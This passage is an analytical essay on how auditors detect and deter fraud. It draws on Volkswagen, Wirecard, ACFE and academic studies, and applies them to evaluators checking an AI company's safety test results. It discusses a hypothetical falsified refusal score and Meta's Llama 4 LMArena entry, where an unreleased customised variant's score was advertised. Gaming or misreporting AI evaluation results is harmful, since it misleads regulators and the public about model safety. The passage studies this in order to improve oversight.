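Some of the evidence also came from checks the companies had not prepared for. Volkswagen had prepared its cars for emissions tests on laboratory rollers, but not for tests on the road with an analyser in the boot. Wirecard had explanations and documents ready for its auditors, but it could not ensure that all 34 of those named on a leaked spreadsheet would support its account when a reporter contacted them.

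However, the outsiders could not end either case by themselves. The *Financial Times* published its findings about the 34 customers in October 2019, but Wirecard's accounts stood for another eight months. Germany's financial regulator had filed a criminal complaint against two of the paper's journalists earlier that year. The West Virginia engineers could publish their measurements, but Volkswagen did not owe them an explanation. The companies gave in only when somebody could withhold something they needed, which was EY's signature on the 2019 accounts for Wirecard and permission to sell the next year's cars for Volkswagen.

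These two cases are famous because the deception failed. If another company has fooled its auditor, its regulator and the press, nobody can write it up as a case study, so we can't conclude from these cases that independent evidence always exposes fraud in the end.

### What auditors did wrong

Auditors can miss fraud because the forgeries are good or because their own work is poor. Journal of Accountancy's *Top 10 Audit Deficiencies* (2001) summarises a study of cases in which the SEC had sanctioned auditors over fraudulent financial statements. The researchers began with 56 cases from 1987 to 1997 and analysed 45 of them. In the other 11 there had been no genuine audit, because nobody did the work or an impostor signed the opinion.

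The SEC's most common complaint, in 80% of the 45 cases, was that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence. For example, some auditors had examined a draft of a sales contract instead of the final version. The SEC alleged a lack of due care in 71% of the cases and a lack of professional scepticism in 60%. In 40%, auditors had relied too much on questioning managers, without corroborating their answers or challenging those that other evidence in the file contradicted.

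In 29% of the cases, the SEC criticised the way auditors had confirmed what customers owed the company. Some had let the client post the letters asking customers to confirm their debts. In 24%, auditors had relied too much on the client's internal controls, sometimes after noting in their files that the client had essentially none. According to the Journal of Accountancy, auditors in many of the cases seem to have noticed a problem and chosen not to pursue it.

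These auditors mostly failed at basic steps that the standards already required, so better work might have exposed some of the frauds. But the SEC sanctions auditors when it believes they fell short, so any sample of sanctioned auditors will show many failings. The 45 cases probably exclude careful auditors who were fooled by an excellent forgery. The study also has no comparison group. Auditors may also gather too little evidence in many audits of honest companies, where nobody finds out because nothing goes wrong.

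### Who finds the frauds that come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about frauds they have investigated. For *Occupational Fraud 2026*, each respondent described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The ACFE used 2,402 of the 10,276 responses.

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and reviews by managers 13%. External auditors uncovered only 2%, although 83% of the organisations had an external audit of their financial statements. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers. People who work on the transactions every day can notice fraud without looking for it. For the same reason, it is valuable for evaluators of an AI company to be able to talk to its staff.

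The survey behind the 2% figure isn't a fair test of external auditors. It covers only frauds that people commit against their own employer, and 90% of the cases involved the theft or misuse of the employer's assets. The median loss was $104,000. An auditor of a billion-dollar company isn't trying to find a theft of that size, because it would not be material to the accounts. Only 6% of cases involved fraudulent financial statements, which are external auditors' main concern. The frauds that external auditors found had a median loss more than twice that of the frauds found through tips.

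Most of the survey's respondents worked as in-house investigators, and only 2% were external auditors. ACFE also excluded cases in which the investigator was not reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. The survey therefore covers frauds that an organisation discovered, investigated and solved, often with its own staff.

With that caveat, the survey supports the standard-setters' view that fraud is harder to detect when senior people commit it. The median fraud lasted 8 months before detection when an ordinary employee committed it, 14 months when a manager did, and 23 months when an owner or executive did.

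One of the report's claims shows how easily such data can mislead. Of the employees who gave tips, 71% worked at organisations that trained their staff to recognise fraud, and 29% did not. ACFE infers that trained employees were more than twice as likely to give a tip. But 67% of all the organisations in the survey provided this training, so most tips would have come from trained employees even if the training had no effect. Allowing for this, they were only about 1.2 times as likely to do so:

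(71 / 67) / (29 / 33) ≈ 1.2

#### Frauds at large companies

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied frauds of the kind that auditors are supposed to find. They started with class actions that shareholders brought between 1996 and 2004 against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They excluded cases that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, since those were more likely to be frivolous. This left 216 alleged frauds. Nearly all such cases settle without an admission of wrongdoing, so the researchers could not establish intent, and some of the 216 may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes.

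For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first brought the problem to light. This was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. For example, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, not Sherron Watkins, the Enron executive who became famous for it.

Employees exposed 17% of the frauds. The media and industry regulators, such as those for health care or energy, exposed 13% each. Auditors exposed 10% and the SEC 7%. The researchers could not rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some of the others, so the true share for employees may be higher. Weighting the cases by the size of fines and settlements raised the media's share to 24%.

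Dyck and colleagues argue that employees and industry regulators do well at uncovering fraud because they come across the relevant information in their ordinary work, while an outsider such as a short seller, who profits if a share price falls, has to search for it. Financial rewards also seem to help. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30% of the money it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

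The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The researchers link this increase to an October 2002 auditing standard that gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. But many companies also changed auditors in those years because Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron, collapsed. New auditors had a strong incentive to expose their predecessor's mistakes before they could be held responsible for them, so the standard may explain only part of the increase.

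### How many frauds never come to light

Studies of detected frauds don't directly measure how many go undetected. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated that number by using Andersen's collapse as a natural experiment. About a fifth of large US listed companies used Andersen as their auditor in 2001. After Enron, all of them had to find a new auditor, and journalists, investors and short sellers examined them with unusual suspicion. Someone was therefore much more likely to notice if a former Andersen client had been committing fraud.

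Suppose that before the scandal a share F of companies was committing fraud, and that the share was the same among Andersen's clients as among everyone else's. Let d be the chance that a fraud comes to light at an ordinary company, and D the chance at a former Andersen client under the extra scrutiny. The frauds one can observe are then F × d at ordinary companies and F × D at former Andersen clients. Dividing the first by the second removes the unknown F:

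(F × d) / (F × D) = d / D

Nobody knows D, the detection rate under extra scrutiny, but it can't be more than 1, so d, the detection rate in normal times, can't be more than the ratio. If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, d is lower than the ratio.

The researchers counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so none could have been a reaction to the new scrutiny. The ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed directly or indirectly, 0.34 for corrections of published accounts that went beyond clerical errors, 0.47 for securities fraud in general, and 0.52 for cases in which the SEC took action over accounting or auditing. Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45, which means that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. They estimate that 10% of large US listed companies were committing securities fraud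 in an average year, with an interval of 7 to 14%.

The weak point is the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies, which seems surprising given that Andersen audited Enron. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that, before Andersen collapsed, its clients had not corrected their accounts more often than similar companies. This is decent evidence, but companies only correct misstatements that somebody has found. If fraud had been one and a half times as common at Andersen's clients, the same ratio of 0.33 would allow a detection rate of up to 50%. The exact figure is therefore less certain than the general conclusion that a large share of frauds stays hidden. As in the earlier study, "fraud" here means alleged fraud.

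### If auditors find few frauds, do audits do little?

Auditors expose about a tenth of the large corporate frauds that come to light, and perhaps only a third of such frauds come to light at all. Together, these figures suggest that auditors expose around 3% of large corporate frauds, but they don't show that audits are nearly useless against fraud.

The 3% figure leaves out frauds that auditors stop early. If an auditor finds a fictitious sale in the draft accounts and makes the company remove it, investors never see the false figure and have nothing to sue over. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe these frauds and that their data do not show which mechanisms prevent fraud.

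Detection statistics also can't show how many people decided against fraud because they expected an audit. Suppose 90 companies commit fraud in a year, 30 of the frauds come to light, and auditors expose three of those. Without audits, the number committing fraud might still have been 90, in which case audits deterred nobody, or it might have been 300, in which case they deterred 210. The detection statistics would be the same either way, although audits would be nearly useless in the first case and very valuable in the second.

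The Andersen study suggests that auditors could find more fraud than they usually do. The ratio of 0.29 means that frauds of the kind auditors expose came to light about 3.4 times as often at former Andersen clients as elsewhere. The new auditors had a strong reason to be suspicious, and so did everyone else watching these companies. Auditing methods had not improved enough in a few months to explain the difference.

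#### Evidence on deterrence

Every organisation in the ACFE survey had suffered a fraud, so the survey can't measure how well audits deter fraud. It can at best show that they limit the damage. Organisations with an external audit had a median loss of $100,000 per fraud, against $150,000 for those without, and their frauds lasted 12 months instead of 15. The differences were larger for surprise audits, with losses of $74,000 against $149,000 and durations of 8 months against 16.

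Even the effect of external audits on losses is doubtful. All 18 of the anti-fraud measures in the survey were associated with lower losses, and the reduction was slightly larger for employee support programmes (36%) than for external audits (33%). Counselling for staff is unlikely to protect a company's money better than an audit does. More plausibly, well-run organisations tend to have all of these measures and lose less to fraud for many reasons.

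An experiment avoids this problem. In more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads, the economist Benjamin Olken randomly chose some in which officials learned in advance that a government audit was certain, while elsewhere the chance was about 4%. Engineers independent of the auditors estimated what each finished road should have cost, and Olken compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. In his 2007 paper, he reported that the promise of an audit reduced the share of spending that was missing by about eight percentage points.

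This is good evidence that audits can deter theft, because the measure would have picked up missing money whether or not an auditor found it. It is weaker evidence about company accounts. An engineer can dig up part of a road and measure the gravel in it, but there is often no equivalent check for a company's profits. Researchers also cannot easily repeat the experiment with large listed companies, because the law requires all of them to have an audit, which leaves no unaudited group for comparison.

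## When a statement proves false, how can an auditor tell whether it was deliberate?

Suppose the auditor reruns the AI company's safety test and the model refuses 71 of the 100 dangerous requests, not the 98 reported. The auditor now knows that the report is false, but not whether the engineer attached the wrong file or the manager altered the log. Because the auditor can't observe intentions, they have to look at what people did and ask how likely those actions would be if the number were a mistake, and how likely if it were a lie.

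### Whose intention counts

A company has no intentions apart from those of the people in it, and several of them may have handled the false number. Suppose the manager altered the log, a second engineer approved the report without opening the log, and the chief executive repeated the 98 to investors. The manager meant to deceive, the engineer was careless, and the chief executive spoke in good faith if she believed the manager.

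Whether someone who reported a false score acted in good faith depends on what she knew at the time. If she had read an email warning her that the true score was 71, she was lying. Her case is harder to judge if she had told her staff that she did not want to see the logs, because she did not know the number was false but had arranged not to find out.

Lawyers call a statement reckless if the speaker does not care whether it is true. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a reckless false statement can be fraudulent but an honestly believed one cannot. The directors of a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power. In fact, it still needed official consent, which it largely failed to get. The directors won because they had believed what they wrote. US federal appeals courts also accept recklessness as a basis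 for securities fraud, but they generally require conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness.

Sometimes a company makes a false statement although no single employee knows enough to lie. One engineer may know that the model scored 71 and another that the report gives 98, but neither has compared the two. Courts disagree about whether employees' separate knowledge can be combined to show that the company intended to deceive. An auditor could reasonably treat such a case as a serious failure of the company's controls.

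What the person intended also matters. Under IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 240 (Updated October 2024)* (2024), the Irish version of the fraud standard, the question is whether the underlying action "is intentional and involves deception". An engineer who chooses to rerun a failed test acts intentionally, but she deceives nobody if she reports both results.

An auditor who suspects fraud has to decide what to do next with much less confidence than a court needs to establish it, and often has only one side's documents. A court can compel witnesses to testify, and it hears the accused's side before it decides. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a civil court usually has to find fraud more likely than not.

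### Comparing the explanations

Evidence separates fraud from error to the extent that it is more likely under one than under the other. In terms of odds:

odds of fraud afterwards = odds of fraud before × P(evidence if fraud) / P(evidence if error)

If the evidence is equally likely whether the false statement was deliberate or an honest error, the fraction is 1 and the evidence doesn't help the auditor tell which it was, however suspicious it looks. The likelihoods below are rough judgments, not measured frequencies.

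| Evidence | If it was an error | If it was fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Every misstatement favours the company | Unlikely for independent mistakes, common if they share a cause | Very likely |
| Results cluster just inside a limit | Unlikely, unless the team stops work as soon as it passes | Likely if passing is the aim |
| The misstatement appears just before a deadline | Fairly likely, because people hurry | Likely |
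| The person responsible gained from it | About as likely as not | Very likely |
| The explanation keeps changing | Fairly likely while people are still looking for the cause | Likely once the auditor disproves the first one |
| The misstatement returns after a correction | Unlikely, unless the correction never reached whoever writes the report | Likely |
| Somebody altered the original record to match | Very unlikely | Fairly likely |

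Most of this evidence has an innocent explanation that an auditor can check. If pollution readings cluster just below a legal limit, the plant may have adjusted its equipment until it complied. An AI company might likewise train each model until it refuses 95% of dangerous requests, the company's threshold for release. Its scores would then cluster at 95% and 96% even if every one was true. The auditor can rerun the tests on a few of those models. The new scores will match the reported ones, apart from random variation, if the reported scores were true, and will tend to fall below the threshold if they were false.

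Gaining from a false statement is weaker evidence of deceit than it seems, because almost everyone at a company gains a little from good results. *Beyond the Numbers*, an interview study of 26 experienced auditors, notes that the standards require auditors to consider managers' motives but give no explicit guidance on how to assess them. The auditors suggested working out which accounts managers would most want to manipulate, and checking up to 100% of the entries in them. Using motive to decide where to look is sounder than using it as proof. A bonus that depends on reaching a score of 95 is a good reason to rerun the test, but it doesn't show that a manager lied, because honest managers have bonuses too.

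Changing explanations are hard to interpret unless the auditor records when they changed. An engineer who first blames a software update and then finds the wrong file has changed her story because she learned something. It is more worrying if a company offers each new explanation only after the auditor has refuted the last, as Volkswagen did with some of its explanations.

### When every mistake favours the company

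Suppose the auditor finds ten mistakes in the company's safety reports, and all ten make the models look safer. If each mistake was independent and equally likely to fall either way, the chance of this is:

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%

This looks like strong evidence of fraud. Suppose the auditor initially thought that 2% of companies with such reports were dishonest, and that a dishonest company's misstatements would always favour it. Noticing the direction of the mistakes would raise the probability of fraud to about 95%.

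However, the calculation compares fraud with only one kind of honest company. If a single faulty formula produced all ten mistakes, they would all fall the same way, and half the time that would be in the company's favor. Selective rechecking can also make honest mistakes one-sided. When a model does worse than expected, the staff look for a fault in the test and often find one. They don't look when the model does well, so the mistakes that remain are the ones that help the company.

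Suppose honest staff make equal numbers of mistakes in each direction, but rechecking removes 90% of those unfavourable to the company. For every 100 favourable mistakes that remain, there are then only 10 unfavourable ones, so the probability that any remaining mistake favours the company is 100/110, or about 91%. The chance that all ten do so is 0.91^10, or about 39%. If honest staff recheck this way, the same ten mistakes raise the probability of fraud from 2% to only about 5%. How strongly the mistakes suggest fraud therefore depends on how the staff decide what to recheck, which an auditor cannot learn from the mistakes alone.

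People can do this without noticing. *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (Hobson, Mayew and colleagues, 2017) describes the theory of motivated reasoning, in which people who prefer one conclusion criticise the evidence against it and readily accept the evidence for it. The paper applies the theory to auditors who would rather not find fraud, but it also fits an engineer who would rather not find that her model is dangerous.

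The auditor can test this explanation by asking for a list of every test the staff reran, with the reason for each. If they reran nearly all the scores below 90 and none of the scores above it, selective rechecking probably explains much of the pattern. The auditor should then recheck some of the high scores. The company still has to correct the reports, because they misled anyone who relied on them, whatever the staff intended. If the staff keep rechecking selectively after the auditor has explained the problem, it becomes much harder to believe that they don't know what they are doing.

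### Why acts of concealment tell more

An engineer who attached the wrong file by mistake would have no reason to change the log. If someone has rewritten the log to match the report, carelessness is a poor explanation, because the change took several deliberate steps and the only obvious reason to make it is to hide the true score. Telling a colleague what to say is similar evidence of intent, as was Volkswagen's use of software that recognised emissions tests.

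Suppose that someone alters the underlying record in 30% of frauds but after only one in 1,000 honest mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the contrast between them is realistic. Finding an alteration would then raise the probability of fraud from 2% to about 86%, and ordinary selective rechecking could not explain the alteration. Finding none would lower the probability only to about 1.4%, because most of the frauds in this example did not need an alteration. In practice, the auditor might also have missed a well-hidden alteration.

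Even so, records can change for innocent reasons. Moving files to a new server can change their dates, and many companies delete old logs on a schedule. The auditor should find out who made the change, whether it affected only records unfavorable to the company, and whether it came before or after the auditor asked for them.

Concealment also shows intent at the time of the concealment, which may come after the false statement. An engineer might attach the wrong file by accident, discover the mistake a month later and alter the log because she fears for her job. The original 98 was then an error, and the fraud began with the cover-up. The difference matters to the chief executive who repeated the number in the meantime, and it affects how many of the company's other reports the auditor should distrust.

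### Can auditors tell when somebody is lying?

Research suggests that people are barely better than chance at recognising a lie when they hear one, which makes it much harder for auditors to establish intention. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special training or aids. On average, they were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

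These judges called 47% of the lies deceptive, but also 39% of the truths. Their judgment that a statement was deceptive therefore raised the odds that it was a lie by a factor of only about 1.2. Suppose an auditor of average ability hears 1,000 statements, of which 20 are lies. The auditor will correctly suspect about 9 of the lies and wrongly suspect about 380 of the truthful statements.

Experienced auditors might do better, since they know what a plausible business looks like and meet the same managers repeatedly. Hobson and colleagues tested 31 auditors with an average of 24 years' experience. Each judged four companies from a pool of ten, five of which were linked to fraud. For each company, they received the financial statements and a transcript of the chief executive answering analysts' questions on a call with investors, and some auditors also received the audio. They then decided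 whether the company had probably been committing fraud in the quarter in question.

The researchers told half the auditors that people who say something they know is untrue often feel uncomfortable, and that signs of this discomfort can help to detect deception. The experiment produced 121 usable judgments:

| | Correct on fraud companies | Correct on other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors without the instruction | 43% | 83% |
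| Auditors with the instruction | 70% | 72% |

Without the instruction, the auditors caught 43% of the frauds and wrongly suspected 17% of the other companies. With it, they caught 70% and wrongly suspected 28%, though the rise in wrong suspicions was not statistically significant in an experiment of this size. The instruction seems to have worked largely by making auditors more willing to suspect fraud, because both groups were about 2.5 times as likely to suspect a fraud company as another company. If one company in 50 were fraudulent, about 19 in 20 of either group's suspicions would be wrong.

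Real audits are probably harder. The researchers told the auditors that half the companies in the pool were fraudulent, which would make anyone suspicious. They also chose eight of the ten calls because a measure of vocal discomfort separated fraudulent companies from the others especially well, so the instruction directed auditors to a cue that was unusually useful in this sample. They counted a company as fraudulent if it later corrected its accounts and the correction was deemed fraudulent or led to a regulatory investigation or a class action.

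Hobson and colleagues assumed that the chief executives of the fraud companies knew about the fraud, but acknowledged that they could not be certain. If an executive sincerely repeats a subordinate's false figures, the auditor has no lie to detect. In an interview about the safety test, the auditor would do better to listen for checkable facts, such as who ran the test and on what day, than for nervousness. An honest engineer may well be nervous too if she has just realised that she sent the wrong file.

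### Meta's Llama 4 and the LMArena leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta faced accusations of cheating on a public ranking of AI models. The case shows that intention can be hard to judge even when most people agree on what happened. LMArena, which runs the ranking, shows users answers from different models, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into a score.

Meta released two Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025. It announced in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that one of them, Maverick, offered excellent performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But people who downloaded Maverick received a different version.

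Meta had disclosed some of this. The entry's name on LMArena ended in "Experimental", and small print with the result described it as optimised for conversation. LMArena had no explicit rule against customised models. However, heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that nothing told readers the result did not apply to the public model. Meta made this worse in its announcement by citing the experimental version's score to support a claim about the released version's value.

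In response, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons that users had voted on. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, it said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its policies and promised to rank the public version. In the published comparisons, the experimental version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). AI News reported that the public version scored below several older rivals, including GPT-4o.

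#### The denial

Meta's best-known denial concerned a different accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on the questions used to test it. The accusation followed an anonymous post, supposedly by a Meta employee who had resigned in protest. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* quotes the post, but nobody has publicly verified who wrote it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that the claim was "simply not true and we would never do that", according to Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*. He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to software that still needed work.

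Even if Al-Dahle was right, his denial does not settle the leaderboard question, because a company can customise an entry without training it on test questions. On that point, Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions of its models, which is probably true but does not explain why the announcement gave the score of a version that nobody could download.

#### Later accounts

Later in April 2025, Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the paper and defended testing before release. Private testing can inflate a score even if every score is measured honestly. If a company tests 27 equally good variants, and chance moves each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. As with the safety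 test that the AI company ran five times, a reader needs to know how many scores the company chose from.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit," as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The article also reports, without quoting him directly, that he confirmed the team used different models for different benchmarks. His remarks are evidence that people inside Meta thought the results misleading. But he had also said that he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. He was also leaving after open disagreements about the company's direction.

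LeCun added that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. If so, Zuckerberg may not have approved the practice beforehand, but he could also have been upset because the model did badly or because the public found out.

Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, goes further and writes that Meta "later admitted" to using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores, but does not quote the admission. Meta had mentioned the experimental chat version on the day of the release, so the LMArena dispute is about whether Meta disclosed enough.

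Somebody at Meta clearly chose to enter a customised model and advertise its score. Under the Irish standard, that makes the action intentional but leaves open whether it involved deception. The partial disclosure is evidence against a plan to deceive, since a company that wanted to hide the difference could have left out the word "experimental". But a company might disclose just enough to defend itself later, knowing that few people read small print. The public evidence doesn't settle which of these happened, or who knew. Drafts of the announcement might settle this, especially if they show that somebody warned that readers would confuse the two versions and a manager kept the wording anyway.

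### What to do with a suspicion

A false accusation of fraud can end an employee's career and drive away a company's lenders, perhaps before anyone has checked the evidence. Other staff may start hiding their mistakes if they see an engineer treated as a criminal after admitting to attaching the wrong file. The auditor may also lose the client or face a lawsuit.

Auditors seem to become too reluctant to suspect fraud as they gain experience. Mark Peecher, one of Hobson's co-authors, said in a University of Illinois news article that new auditors tend to see fraud where there is none, and that over time they learn not to "cry wolf". He added that they then risk seeing more innocence than there is.

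An auditor can avoid both mistakes by requiring much stronger evidence to make an accusation than to do more work. Suppose the auditor puts the probability of fraud at 5%, and a missed fraud would cost investors $5 million. Extra work would cost $20,000 and, if there is fraud, have a 50% chance of exposing it. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.5 × $5 million, or $125,000, so the work is well worth doing, but an accusation on the same evidence would be wrong 19 times out of 20.

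The auditor can usually extend the audit without accusing anyone. For the safety test, this might mean copying the original logs before asking about them, speaking separately to the people who ran the test, and rerunning other tests that the same manager reported. If the answers suggest that a manager was involved, the auditor should take the matter to somebody more senior who had no part in it, such as the board's audit committee. The auditor can report that the true score was 71 and that somebody changed the log, without stating why.

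Withdrawing from the audit is a last resort, and an auditor should take legal advice first, because the law may restrict withdrawal or require a report to a regulator. Withdrawing makes sense when the people under suspicion control most of the remaining evidence and the board will not investigate them or give the auditor another way to get that evidence. More work would then mostly produce more documents from the same people. But if the auditor leaves without explaining why, the public learns very little, and the company can look for a replacement who asks fewer questions. The auditor should therefore state publicly what the company refused to provide, where the law and the contract allow it.

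## How do incentives change what an audit finds?

What an audit finds depends on what the auditor and the company's managers stand to gain and lose, as well as on how good the checks are. The auditor knows that the company can often hire another auditor next year if they ask too many questions, but also that missing a fraud could lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. The managers are more likely to cheat if they expect nobody to notice.

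People who make honest mistakes aren't responding to the audit, but people who commit fraud may be. A manager who hears that the auditor no longer opens attachments might alter a log as a result, but the same news wouldn't cause an engineer to attach the wrong file by mistake. *Configuration of Detection Software* makes the same distinction for fraud-detection software. Decision theory treats fraudsters' behaviour as fixed, whereas game theory allows for fraudsters who adapt to the software.

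### When does fraud pay?

Suppose a manager gains g from a false safety report if nobody finds out, and loses P if the auditor catches it. The auditor uses a certain check a fraction a of the time, and each time it has a probability d of exposing the fraud. The chance of exposure is then a × d, and the manager's expected gain from cheating is:

(1 − ad) × g − ad × P

Fraud pays when this is above zero, which is the case whenever:

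ad < g / (g + P)

If g is 10 and P is 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 0.2. A manager who thinks only about the money will cheat if the chance of exposure is below one in five.

A check that exposes only 10% of frauds, such as reading documents that the manager supplied, doesn't deter this manager even if the auditor uses it every time. The manager can still expect to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40, or 5. The check would deter the manager only if the penalty rose above 90, nine times the gain. A check that exposes half of all frauds, such as an unannounced rerun of the safety test, reaches the threshold if the auditor uses it in 40% of cases.

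### What does the auditor gain by checking?

The auditor has a choice to make too. Let c be the cost of the check and L the auditor's loss from a missed fraud, in damages, fines and departing clients. If a share f of managers cheat, the check saves the auditor d × f × L on average, so it is worth the cost only if:

f > c / (dL)

With c at 1, d at 0.5 and L at 20, the threshold is 10%. If fewer than 10% of managers cheat, the auditor saves money by skipping the check, which makes cheating more attractive. If more than 10% cheat, the auditor always checks, and cheating is no longer worthwhile. In equilibrium, 10% of managers cheat and the auditor checks 40% of the time, so neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

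The table shows how the equilibrium changes with the numbers, for 1,000 companies whose managers would all cheat if it paid.

| Situation | How often the auditor checks | Frauds | Frauds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 100 | 20 |
| Penalty for fraud rises from 40 to 90 | 20% | 100 | 10 |
| Auditor's loss from a missed fraud doubles | 40% | 50 | 10 |
| Cost of the check halves | 40% | 50 | 10 |
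| Check exposes every fraud | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| Check exposes only 10% of frauds | 100% | 1,000 | 100 |

Raising the penalty for fraud doesn't reduce fraud here. The auditor responds by checking half as often, so managers are as tempted as before and more frauds go undetected. A higher penalty would reduce fraud if a rule kept the auditor checking 40% of the time, because the chance of exposure would stay at 20% while the threshold for deterring fraud fell to 10%. This is one argument for auditing standards that require some tests however low the risk appears, as existing standards do for journal entries.

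The number of frauds found is a poor guide to how well the audit works, as is true of real detection statistics. The auditors with the weakest check find the most fraud, because everyone they audit is cheating.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Both sides know all the numbers and care only about the average payoff, so a certain loss of 20 is no worse for them than a one-in-ten chance of losing 200. Managers have no moral objection to fraud. The check never flags an honest company, and managers can't make it less effective by forging better documents. The auditor reports every fraud they find. The game is useful for seeing in which direction a change in incentives would shift behavior, but the 10% is not a forecast.

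### Do real auditors think strategically?

Accounting researchers have studied more elaborate versions of this game since at least 1990. In *Assessing Audit Risk from Errors and Irregularities*, Shibano (1990) separated the risk that an auditor misses accidental errors from the risk that they miss intentional misstatements. He called only the second risk strategic, because it involves the auditor and the auditee responding to each other. A critique published alongside the paper, *Discussion of Assessing Audit Risk from Errors and Irregularities* (1990), questioned whether the two sides could know as much about each other as the model assumed. It also objected that Shibano had taken the payoffs as given, and that the results might change if auditors could choose their sample size or sample in stages. Matsumura and Tucker studied how evidence is gathered in 1992, in work that *Optimal dynamic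 auditing based on game theory* (Anastasopoulos and Asteriou, 2019) associates with statistical sampling.

The game also assumes that auditors can judge how likely fraud is. In laboratory experiments that Bloomfield reported in 1997, people playing the auditor found this harder when their best strategy depended heavily on that risk, particularly when they faced high legal liability and the company had strong internal controls. One reason may be that higher liability makes small differences in risk matter. In the simple game, if a missed fraud costs the auditor 200 instead of 20, the check becomes worthwhile once 1% of managers cheat. The auditor then has to tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, which would not have mattered at the lower liability. Bloomfield concluded that models that assume accurate risk assessment are likely to predict behaviour poorly in such settings. Higher liability may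 therefore reduce fraud less than the table suggests.

Auditors concentrate on the accounts they think are most likely to be wrong, and a manager who knows this can put the false figure somewhere else. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* tested this with an audit game involving several accounts. Without prompting, the auditors focused on the "high-risk" accounts. When a prompt asked them to think about what managers expected and how they would respond, they did more work, and nearly all of the increase went to the "low-risk" accounts. Giving auditors more resources also increased total work, but didn't replace the prompt's effect. An AI evaluator could use the same prompt with little effort. If everyone examines a model's answers to dangerous requests, somebody should occasionally check a routine detail, such as whether the company tested the model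 it later released.

Managers may also respond to what they believe about the auditor. A study described in the University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* suggests that auditors may be able to prevent fraud without costly extra procedures by signalling that they plan to audit strategically. They can still keep their tests unpredictable by announcing that there will be surprise checks without revealing where.

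However, audits seem to deter misreporting least when the incentive to misreport is strongest. Schneider and Wilner (1992), in *Evidence of Auditing as a Deterrent to Financial Reporting Irregularities*, asked people about three case scenarios. Auditing had a strong deterrent effect when the amounts were material, the misstatement exaggerated the company's assets, the accounting rule was clear, and there was little incentive to misstate income. An AI company under pressure to release a model, with no agreed definition of a refusal, has neither a clear rule nor a weak incentive. These were responses to hypothetical cases, though, and people may behave differently when their own bonus is at stake.

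### What if the auditor would rather not report?

An auditor who finds fraud but doesn't report it deters nobody. Suppose an auditor would lose future fees worth 50 by reporting a client's fraud, but would lose 500 if somebody exposed a false report. If the chance of exposure is 2%, the expected loss from lying is only 10, so an unscrupulous auditor will protect the client. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is 100, so even an unscrupulous auditor does better by reporting the fraud.

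Incentives can distort an audit without outright bribery. *An experimental investigation of self-serving* notes that managers can put immediate pressure on an auditor who disagrees with them, whereas any penalty for a wrong report is uncertain and may come years later. Vague standards make it easier for the auditor to justify giving in. The SEC describes less direct pressures, including tight deadlines, low fees and accounting firms' desire for high client satisfaction ratings. An auditor who wants a good rating may sincerely conclude that further questions are unnecessary.

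It is easier to measure how much incentives affect audit findings for pollution than for company accounts, because someone else can remeasure emissions from the same chimney.

### The Gujarat experiment

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, certain polluting factories must have an environmental audit every year. The state's High Court introduced the requirement in 1996 because it thought government inspections were failing. Auditors visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure its air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

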